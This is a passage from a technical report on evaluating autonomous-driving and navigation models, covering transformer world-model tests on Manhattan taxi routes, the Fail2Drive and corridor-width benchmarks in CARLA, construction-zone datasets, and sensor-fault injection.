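| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Random walks | A random start, then a random legal move at every intersection | 91 million | 1.6 billion parameters |

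The test data covers the same streets as the training data, but no pair of origin and destination appears in both.

On those trips, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning that they followed existing streets and ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. When the researchers checked single moves, the model's top choice was legal in nearly 100% of cases.

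### Why legal next turns prove little

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the single-move check with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because it can make an illegal move only after a column fills up.

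They therefore designed two measures that look further ahead. The compression measure checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. Suppose one ride reaches an intersection from the north and another from the west, and both have the same destination. The same streets lie ahead, so any continuation that is legal after one ride is legal after the other. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after the first ride. The pair passes only if the model gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second ride.

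The distinction measure checks the opposite case, in which two rides have reached different places or have different destinations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
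|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The single-move check doesn't distinguish the three models, but the random-walk model does far better than the other two on the new measures. Vafa and colleagues still concluded that none of the three had recovered the street map. They also drew the map implied by each model's routes, and these maps included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. Random errors therefore can't explain the flaws in the models' maps, but errors that follow a pattern, such as a model losing track of its position on long rides, still could.

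### What happened when the researchers overrode moves

For the detour test, the researchers let each model produce a route one move at a time and replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The random version substituted a random legal move, and the adversarial version substituted the legal move that the model rated least likely. The table gives the share of valid routes at each override probability. The researchers always kept the destination reachable in fewer than 100 moves, so a model with a perfect map would score 1.00 throughout.

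| Training routes | Replacement move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
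| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

A 1% chance of an override sounds small, but it applies to every move. The appendix gives 41,641 items for 1,000 shortest-path validation rides, or 41.6 per ride. Three of those are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves about 38.6 moves. If a single override ruined every ride, the expected share of valid routes would be:

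0.99 × 0.99^38.6 = 0.67

The first 0.99 is the model's success rate without overrides, and the second is the chance that a given move is not overridden. The result matches the table, so the shortest-path model seems to have had almost no ability to recover. The match is only approximate, because the 0.67 has a standard error of 0.05. A score of 0.69 would have implied rides of 36 moves, and a score of 0.72 would have implied 32. Some overrides also change nothing, since an intersection may have only one legal exit.

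At an override rate of 10%, the same formula predicts 0.02, while the model scored 0.09. Short rides could explain the gap even if the model never recovered from an override, because they often have no overrides and the formula uses only the average ride length. At that rate, a ride of ten moves has a 35% chance of having no override.

### Overrides reported as street closures

In terms of the small grid, this is a forced-detour test. The researchers closed no streets, and a model could take its original choice of street the next time it passed. Public accounts instead described changes to the map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the researchers "closed some streets and added detours", and quoted Vafa saying that accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". Live Science repeated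 the quotation, and TechSpot presented the closures as fact. Brodsky, in *How smart is machine intelligence?*, an IBM article that quotes co-author Ashesh Rambachan, wrote of "simple changes to the city map".

The 67% is the shortest-path model's score when the researchers randomly overrode 1% of its moves. MIT also wrote that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model still produced valid routes 99–100% of the time when the researchers overrode up to 10% of its moves.

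Closing streets and overriding the model's moves could easily give different results. Closing 1% of Manhattan's streets would shut about 98 of them. If the tester picked them at random, a ride of 38.6 moves would meet a closure about as often as it meets an override. But a closure stays in place, and it stops the model from taking a street, whereas an override sends it down a street it didn't choose, into a part of the city it may never have crossed on the way to that destination. A closure might therefore do less damage the first time, but more if the model kept choosing the same street. To find out, a tester would have to refuse the closed move, let the model pick another, and keep the street shut for the rest of the ride.

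### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal map to see whether it was as incoherent as the model's output suggested. They concluded that the map is highly accurate, but that the model sometimes fails to track its position on it.

At each step, the model holds 1,600 numbers in each of its 48 layers. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged these numbers over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a signature. They then used the closest signature to identify the current position on new rides. This was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

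A position can be readable from a network even if the network doesn't use it, so the researchers tested whether changing the position inside the model changed its moves. They picked two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. When the ride reached one of them, they subtracted that intersection's signature and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that would have been correct from the other intersection. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in only 8% of cases when they used signatures of random intersections.

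For the streets, they trained a simple readout to predict which intersection each legal move leads to. It was right for 89.2% of moves at intersections held out of its training, compared with 0.03% when they shuffled the answers. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of 18–32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model's ability to stay on real streets is therefore separate from its ability to reach the destination.

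The errors occur because the intersections' signatures overlap, since the model fits more than 4,500 of them mostly into 244 dimensions. The overlap is harmless while the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens, another intersection's signature can dominate, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but illegal at its actual position. Many of these mix-ups have no effect, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signatures.

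Beckmann and colleagues also repeated the hardest detour test, with a 75% chance that the tester imposes the least likely legal move. Of 10,000 rides, 63.6% stopped at the destination, 25.6% included an illegal move and 10.7% stopped somewhere else. The arrival rate is close to the 66% that Vafa and colleagues reported. A single forced move weakened the position signal no more than a move the model chose. The damage built up over many forced moves, which took the ride far from its destination along a very unusual path.

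If detour rides fail because the position is lost, restoring it should help. The researchers added the correct intersection's signature after every move, and the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but the edit prevented only about a quarter of the failures. In the rest, the edit may have been too weak to restore the position fully, or something else may also go wrong.

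### Longer trips than the training data contain

Random walks meander, so a ride in the training data can last 50 moves and still end close to where it began. Half of the training rides start nine moves or fewer from their destination, counted along the shortest path. The median was 32 moves for the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the model's map. Beckmann and colleagues call testing on these more distant destinations the stress test. In their version, the random-walk model reached the destination on 81% of trips and made an illegal move on 8.5%.

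The illegal moves cluster late in long trips. In the stress test, 57.4% of them happened when the car had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations account for 5.4% of the steps in the stress test and 0.1% in ordinary rides.

To test the effect of distance more directly, the researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. They then repeated the compression test and counted the illegal moves in the continuations.

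| Moves from the shared intersection to the destination | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

In 419 of the 420 combinations, the model's internal state gave the correct shared intersection after both routes, so the model went wrong later in the continuation. A low compression score therefore doesn't show, contrary to Vafa and colleagues' interpretation, that the model failed to identify the two routes as leading to the same place.

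For the same reason, the overall compression score depends on the mix of distances. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the random-walk model and got 0.52, lower than the 0.68 in the original paper's main results. The score is also uninformative for a model that can barely navigate, because the model's continuations can be consistent even when they are wrong. Early in one training run, a model scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on real streets.

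The unfamiliar distances explain the errors, but the errors still matter because the task doesn't limit a taxi to trips of nine moves, and a passenger who wants to cross Manhattan needs a system that works at 32. Closures and forced detours impose an unexpected route and also make the trip longer. Comparing each detour ride with an undisturbed ride of the same length and remaining distance would separate the two effects.

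### Why varied training routes help

Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them has no examples of recovering from one. After one override, it is in a situation its training data don't cover, much like an imitation planner that has drifted out of its lane. Random walks contain wrong turns of every kind, so for a model trained on them, an override produces a sequence that resembles the training data.

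The random-walk model also had more routes to learn from, and it had far more parameters than the shortest-path model. Results from the noisy shortest-path model help rule these out as the main explanation. That model is as large as the random-walk model and, according to Beckmann and colleagues' training budgets, processed more data in total (8.4 billion items, counting repeats, against 4.7 billion). It still produced no valid routes at the 50% override rate. Adding noise to the street lengths varies the routes, but every route still heads efficiently for its destination.

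Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two existing models that had learned from lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from synthetic games. When each move had a 10% chance of being randomly overridden, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%.

The internal measurements support this account. Using the same signature method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one, so their defence of the internal map applies only to the random-walk model. The widely quoted 67% comes from the shortest-path model, and the original conclusion that this model never learned the street map still looks sound.

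Changes to the training objective have had smaller effects. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. Beckmann and colleagues ran the hardest detour test on a small random-walk model trained with this extra task. It succeeded in 78.5% of rides, compared with 77.5% for the same design without the task. Both did better than the large model, but they had trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, warn that training a model to predict several moves ahead can encourage illegal shortcuts. They report better robustness on Manhattan rides when they also tie those predictions to the model's later internal states.

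Vafa and colleagues' detour test doesn't limit the length of a ride, so it counts a ride as valid even if it is much longer than necessary. On 120 trips between points 10–25 moves apart, the random-walk model's completed rides averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest path, which few passengers would accept. Beckmann and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1.26 by adjusting one internal signal, but the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. A detour test for a driving system should limit distance as well as check that the car arrives.

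### From turn lists to a vehicle

We can't infer from either Manhattan study how often a self-driving car would fail at a closed road. The model works out its position from the list of moves alone. A robotaxi can use its sensors to correct its position estimate at every intersection, which should prevent many of the errors that Beckmann and colleagues found. A robotaxi that searches for routes on an explicit map also can't plan a turn into a street that isn't on that map.

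A car can also fail in ways that a list of turns can't reproduce. It may detect a barrier or sign too late, misidentify which street the sign refers to, or fail to find somewhere to turn around in traffic. The turn-list model can't be tested on known closures because it has no input for marking a street as closed.

To run these tests on a complete driving system in CARLA, a tester first has to remove the contest's 30-metre limit on leaving the assigned route, because in the small grid a car that correctly turned back at C and drove towards E would exceed it. The tester would then have to assign only a destination, keep C–F closed for the whole run, and judge the car on whether it arrives legally and how far it drives beyond the unavoidable 550 metres.

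## Blocking the lane ahead

When an obstacle blocks its lane, a self-driving car can go around it, stop, or hit it. Hitting it is always wrong, but whether to pass or stop depends on the road. The car should pass a parked van if the opposite lane is free, and wait if hay bales fill the road from edge to edge. If the obstacle is a cone in the next lane, the car should drive on. A tester therefore has to decide the correct response to each situation before the run, and needs a score that distinguishes stopping from crashing.

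### The same route with and without the change

Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive from 100 pairs of routes in CARLA's Town 13, a map of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The routes average 219 metres, so each has room for only one situation and a failure is easy to trace. The ordinary route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or none, while the changed route contains one of 17 new types. The benchmark's rules forbid developers to train on these new types.

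Seven learned systems drove every route with three seeds. The table gives their success rates, with the privileged expert in the last row.

| System | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
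| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Expert | The simulator's true state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report an average drop in success of 22.8%, which is the mean of the seven relative drops. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48% on the changed routes.

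### Which changes cause the failures

The 17 classes fall into four categories, according to the response they require. To compare the categories, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score and the success rate in a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, and it is zero if no run succeeds. The next table shows it for the four strongest learned systems on the changed routes, with the relative change from the ordinary routes in brackets.

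| Required response | Example | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on past something irrelevant | Construction site beside the lane | 82.3 (+4%) | 86.8 (−6%) | 93.7 (−2%) | 82.9 (−14%) |
| Slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object | Deer instead of a pedestrian | 70.9 (−6%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 86.6 (−6%) |
| Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | Car parked at an odd angle | 40.8 (−27%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 36.2 (−44%) |
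| Do something rare in the training data | Wait at a fully blocked road | 42.6 (−47%) | 31.2 (−64%) | 47.2 (−44%) | 36.7 (−60%) |

The systems cope fairly well with distractions and with unfamiliar things that require braking. They do much worse when they have to steer round unfamiliar obstacles, although they were already weak at steering round familiar ones, with harmonic means between 56 and 68. The largest losses come from situations that require behaviour that is rare in the training data.

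On the fully blocked road, the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can finish the route. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, at 26.7%. In one of its collisions, it correctly detected a vehicle in the way but still planned to continue at full speed.

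The ordinary route in these pairs has no obstacle, so the drop measures whether a system can stop for a blocked road, not whether it can transfer that skill from familiar blockages to new ones. Because every obstacle in standard CARLA training leaves a way past, the systems have had little reason to learn to wait.

A harder version puts a large wall across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four systems' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and described a vehicle that was also in the picture. The pictures can't fully explain the failures, because a harmonic mean of zero means that no run succeeded, including on the route with a plain brick wall. TransFuser++ also failed, even though its lidar measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it.

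Changes to construction sites suggest that the systems have learned to associate changing lanes with particular objects instead of with a blocked lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the large sign standing. The site still blocked the lane in both cases. All four systems also scored poorly, between 11 and 23, on obstacles built from unusual objects, although these were plainly visible to both camera and lidar.

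The same associations cause unnecessary manoeuvres when the cue appears in the wrong place. When a construction site was beside its lane, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to move left, but usually drove on. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in front of it, and it also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line. Many of these runs still count as successes, because an unnecessary swerve does no harm if the other lane is empty. The two systems' average speed fell by about 10% on such routes. Testers can detect these overreactions by recording speed and lane position as well as the success rate.

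The result for each class comes from few routes, because 100 pairs divided among 17 classes is about six pairs each. A drop from 100 to 0 is still convincing, but smaller differences between classes may be due to chance.

### Narrowing a gap step by step

Fail2Drive compares two conditions, so it can show that a system fails at a blocked road but not the width at which it starts to fail. The preprint *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) varies one measured quantity in small steps to find where the system's behaviour changes.

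In their main test, Bulat and colleagues place two parked cars on either side of the road in CARLA. They vary the gap between the cars across 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero, and run each system at every width with three seeds. The test vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and they add 23 centimetres on each side for mirrors and clearance, so they certify a width as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres. Eight widths are passable and four are blocked, which gives 24 passable and 12 blocked runs per system.

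For each width, they estimate two probabilities:

- Commitment is the probability that the system attempts the passage.
- Competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything.

They then look for the width at which each probability crosses one half. If the outcomes are mixed, they fit a logistic curve:

P(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the corridor width, β is the steepness of the curve and x* is the boundary, the width at which P is one half. If a system fails at every width below some point and succeeds at every width above it, no fit is needed, and the boundary is the midpoint between the widest failure and the narrowest success. The dangerous range lies between the commitment and competence boundaries, where the system usually tries to pass but usually fails to do so cleanly.

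| System | Usually attempts the gap from | Usually passes cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m | 0 |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m | 0 |

TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, has almost no dangerous range of gap widths. HiP-AD can pass through narrower gaps than TFv6, but between about 2.2 and 2.5 metres it tends to attempt the pass and scrape a car. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove at the parked cars even when the corridor was completely closed, and BridgeDrive pushed one car up to 55 metres.

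A refusal also counts as a run without a clean pass, so the competence boundary measures skill only at widths where the system tries to pass. The expert's boundary is 3.14 metres, but this does not show that it would have hit something at 2.9 metres, because it never tried to pass at that width.

A boundary also applies only to the type of obstacle used to measure it. SimLingo needed the widest gap of any system between parked cars, but in a second series, where street barriers and a vending machine formed the corridor, it passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any system. In another series, 14 different objects stood half a metre into the lane and left about eight metres free. TFv6 passed 12 of them every time but did not pass the vending machine or a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Testers should therefore repeat a width sweep with different types of obstacle.

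### Scoring the decision

Since every width has a known right answer, Bulat and colleagues can also score the decision itself:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs with a clean pass + share of blocked runs with a stop)

A system that always stops gets every passable run wrong and every blocked run right, so it scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. A system that always goes and never touches anything in a passable gap scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. If it scrapes something in a fifth of the passable gaps, it scores 0.4.

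The two halves have equal weight so that the larger number of passable runs doesn't favor drivers that never stop. With eight passable widths and four blocked ones, a skilled driver that never stopped would be right in 67% of all runs.

The overall results average three series of tests. One uses the corridor between parked cars, and the other two are left turns across oncoming traffic, where the time between two cars replaces the corridor width. If the gap is too short to cross from a standstill or while rolling, the car should wait.

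| System | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.74 | 0.67–0.81 | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.68 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 (best of three versions) | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 72.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 0.49 | 0.41–0.57 | 59.5 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 0.39–0.49 | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 | 0.19–0.36 | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 0.18–0.35 | 71.8 |

Four of the six learned systems score below 0.5, so on this measure they make worse decisions than a car that never moves. BridgeDrive has a higher driving score than TransFuser++ but about half its decision accuracy.

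Moving obstacles account for much of the weakness. TFv6 stopped in all 12 blocked runs between the parked cars, but it waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps in traffic that were too short. BridgeDrive waited at 3 and the other learned systems at none. Even the expert, the reference driver, waited at only 13, so it was wrong more than half the time.

The expert also lost points for caution. It scored 0.79 and 0.68 on the two series with oncoming traffic and averaged 0.74 across all three, so it must have scored about 0.75 on the series with parked cars. It stopped in every blocked run of that series, so it must have driven through only about half of the passable ones.

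A system's average can also rise when the system has become more dangerous. Bulat and colleagues ran the same kind of test on X-Mobility, a navigation policy for warehouse robots. On gaps between stacked cartons, the original version stopped in all 15 blocked runs but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 passable ones. They then trained the whole model further on demonstrations from two other types of gap. The new version passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but hit the cartons in all 15 blocked ones. Its average over all three types of gap rose from 0.34 to 0.50, which looks like an improvement unless passable and blocked runs are reported separately.

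### Why a crash can score more than a stop

CARLA's driving score often ranks these systems differently because it doesn't reward a correct decision to stop. At the four blocked widths, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs but averaged 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time averaged 40.6 (TransFuser++), 39.1 (TFv6) and 37.8 (the expert).

The reason is that the formula multiplies route completion (R) by the infraction penalty (P). A car that stops at a permanent blockage keeps P at 1 but gets no credit for the road beyond it, while a car that pushes through completes the route but lowers P by making contact. The next table shows the scores for a hypothetical blockage 40% of the way along a route, using the penalties from both versions of CARLA's rules.

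| What the car does | R | Score under version 2.0 | Score under version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without any infraction | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Stops and exceeds the scenario's time limit | 40 | 28.0 | 28.6 |
| Pushes through, one vehicle collision | 100 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Pushes through, two vehicle collisions | 100 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Pushes through, three vehicle collisions | 100 | 21.6 | 32.3 |

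Stopping scores higher than a single collision only if the blockage is more than 60% of the way along the route, or 59% under the newer rules. A tester could therefore reverse the ranking of two systems just by moving the parked cars further along the route.

Pushing through doesn't always score higher than stopping, plausibly because of extra collisions. BridgeDrive also hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs but averaged only 36.1, less than the systems that stopped. Its average is close to the score for two collisions under the older rules, while SimLingo's 52.2 is between the scores for one and two.

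The newer formula makes the problem worse for cars that collide repeatedly. It is meant to end the reward for stopping early by reducing the penalty for each additional infraction, but stopping early is correct at a blocked road. In the example, the old formula scores two collisions below a clean stop, and the newer one scores them above it.

Replacing the driving score with the success rate doesn't help, because the success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction, so a car that waits forever fails just like one that crashes. Fail2Drive avoids this by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can complete the route and score 100. This works for a temporary blockage, such as a lorry unloading. For a permanent one, the tester can end the route just before the obstacle, use decision accuracy, or leave a second road open and check that the car reroutes.

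### Checking that the right answer is right

Gerstenecker and colleagues rely on their privileged expert to show that a situation can be solved. But if the expert fails, the situation may be impossible or the expert may be bad at it.

Bulat and colleagues found that the expert from the Fail2Drive software was unreliable in one series, where a vending machine stuck out 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane. The machine always left at least 2.32 metres free, slightly more than the team's limit for a passable gap, but the expert hit it in all 36 runs. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs and TransFuser++ in eight, so a tester who relied on the expert would have wrongly labelled the whole series impossible.

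The expert, a program called PDM-Lite, avoids obstacles by shifting its route according to a script, and only around objects the script covers. It doesn't register the barriers in the second corridor series, so Bulat and colleagues left it out of those tests. Its mistakes can also spread, because developers train other systems on its driving. TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from its demonstrations, and both hit the vending machine in every run. SimLingo also hit it in every run, and *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimLingo learned from PDM-Lite too.

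The success of an expert that reads the simulator's true state can also be misleading. Such an expert stops at a wall printed with a picture of a road because it has direct access to the wall's position. This proves that the route is solvable with perfect information, but not that a system with one camera could tell the picture from a real road.

Measuring the gap avoids these problems, but the 2.30-metre limit between blocked and passable is a convention. One of the four blocked widths, 2.07 metres, is wider than the car. The first version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without touching anything, and Bulat and colleagues excluded those runs from the decision accuracy. Passable labels near the limit are just as debatable. At 2.32 metres, the car has 24 centimetres on each side, and many careful drivers would refuse such a gap at normal speed. TFv6 refused the gap in 8 of its 24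 passable runs, and the measure counts all 8 refusals as errors.

The researchers tested how much the conventions affect the results by counting the 2.07-metre gap as passable and, separately, by changing the safety margin for oncoming traffic. The expert stayed first, with scores from 0.70 to 0.83, and TFv6 stayed second, with 0.58 to 0.64. SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed last. The systems in the middle changed places, so their order means little.

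The obstacle also has to stay where the tester put it. Bulat and colleagues tried 23 roadside objects for one series, and seven passed the geometric checks but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulator's physics started. A tester should therefore load every scene, let the objects settle and measure their positions again before any system drives. Even this may miss some failures. In one variant that passed the checks, a vending machine fell over in every run before the car arrived, and the researchers discarded the results.

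### Construction zones

Construction zones combine most of these difficulties. Cones shift the lane, old markings contradict temporary ones, and workers sometimes direct traffic by hand. Public driving datasets contain few work zones, so Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, collected images of more than 5,000 of them in 18 US cities and labelled 15 types of object, from cones and barriers to arrow boards and workers. They also recorded 360 different texts on temporary signs.

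Two general-purpose detectors that accept any object name as a query did badly on these scenes. The better one reached an average precision of 4.2 out of 100, compared with about 30 for detectors that Ghosh and colleagues trained on their own images. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, so the figures probably understate the difficulty.

One of their sequences shows why a scene may need more than one right answer. A worker holds up a STOP sign, then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes. The cones, vehicles and road stay the same, but the correct response changes from waiting to driving. A test of this situation needs a right answer for each moment, and the car should fail if it moves too early or never moves.

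The right action in a work zone also varies by country. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge, lists the expected action for several countries. In the US example, the driver obeys a flagger and merges early. In the Chinese example, old lane markings remain visible between the cones, and the driver has to follow the temporary markings.

ROADWork also includes a drivable path for many scenes, which Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed from videos of cars driving through them. An open-loop test can use these paths to check whether a system proposes a similar one, but not whether it would recover after a wrong turn between the cones. *WorkDrive* (2026) points out that the data don't include the reasons for the driver's choices.

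*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) gives a more specific list of what to test. It sorts the difficulties of planners based on vision-language models into eight patterns, including dead ends, lanes that shift across the work zone, large work vehicles, and overreaction to signs. One pattern involves dense rows of drums or cones on the sidewalk, similar to the harmless construction sites in Fail2Drive.

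Closed-loop tests of construction zones are newer. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that interPlan, an earlier benchmark for rare and difficult situations, tests planners without sensor input. It therefore can't show whether a system would misread a sign or overlook a cone. Two datasets from 2026 instead test complete systems in the CARLA simulator.

*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle et al., 2026) combines simulated work zones with recordings from a German motorway. The six simulated layouts include a closed lane, a lane shift and a section where traffic runs in both directions on one carriageway. Each comes in a left-handed and a right-handed form, with or without a vehicle ahead that hides the signs and barriers, which makes 24 scenarios. A setting changes the signs, barriers and marking colours to match one of six regional standards, so a tester can keep the layout fixed and check whether a system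 trained on white temporary markings also follows yellow or orange ones.

Xie and colleagues ran two planners, UniAD and VAD, once each on 85 simulated routes in a town absent from training. About half of the routes contained work zones. The driving scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. UniAD completed 80% of the route on average and VAD 76%, but VAD committed fewer infractions. As with the parked cars, the combined score didn't show that one planner drove more boldly and the other more carefully.

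VAD failed on the real recordings when trained only on simulated scenes. Its proposed daytime path was on average 8.3 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.62 metres after training on the real motorway and 0.53 metres after training on both. The comparison favours the real data because the training and test recordings come from the same six-to-seven-kilometre construction corridor. Testing at a second construction site would show how much of the advantage comes from using real images and how much from familiarity with that stretch of road.

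Sahu, Qian and colleagues designed 76 work-zone scenarios in six CARLA towns for *WZPlanner* (2026). They ran each scenario in clear weather, in fog and in a storm at night, for a total of 228 routes, and compared their own planner, BF++, with SimLingo and TransFuser++. BF++ had trained on simulated work zones in two of the six towns, while the other two had no additional training on this dataset.

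| System | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 64.5 | 33.3% |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 38.2% |

The main comparison covers the 211 routes that had results for every system when the researchers fixed the set. SimLingo drove more of these routes perfectly than BF++, but it did worse on the rest and had a lower driving score. BF++ completed 87% of the distance on average, against 74% for SimLingo, and had fewer collisions (47 against 71). Its lead in driving score could be chance once repeated runs of the same layout are grouped together. TransFuser++ succeeded on only 1.5% of the routes.

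Part of BF++'s safety probably comes from a hand-written rule that slows or stops the car regardless of what the network proposes. The rule uses a separate lidar to measure the distance to anything in the car's path. The network's accuracy in locating the edges of work zones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.72 on simulated images from its two training towns to 0.16 on images from four other towns. To evaluate the learned planner, testers should therefore run it with and without the braking rule and report results from the training towns separately.

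## Adding sensor noise and control errors

In the lane-blocking tests, the sensors worked normally and the car carried out the planner's commands. On real roads, mud covers part of a camera's view, the position estimate drifts, and crosswinds push the car sideways. To test how the system handles such faults, a tester adds a known error to one signal, drives the same routes with and without it, and compares the results. The tester chooses the signal and the error's type, strength and duration.

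### Choosing the signal and the fault

| Signal | Fault | What the tester changes | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Motion blur | Smears each image in one direction | Length of the smear |
| Camera | Glare | Whitens part or all of the image | Size and brightness of the white area |
| Camera | Rain | Adds streaks, or drops that distort the view | Number and size of the drops |
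| Camera | Dropped frames | Withholds images | Share of frames lost, length of each gap |
| Lidar | Missing beams | Deletes some of the scanner's rows of points | Number of rows |
| Lidar | Fog | Deletes distant points and adds false ones nearby | How quickly points disappear with distance |
| Position estimate | Offset | Shifts or rotates the reported position | Metres and degrees |
| Map | Outdated line | Moves or deletes a lane line on the car's map only | Size of the change |
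| Controls | Execution error | Adds an error to the acceleration or steering command | Size and persistence of the error |

Testers can simulate bad weather in two ways. They can add fog or a storm to the simulated scene, as in the work-zone tests by Sahu and colleagues. They can also leave the scene clear and alter the camera images or lidar data after the simulator produces them, which lets them degrade one sensor's data without affecting the others.

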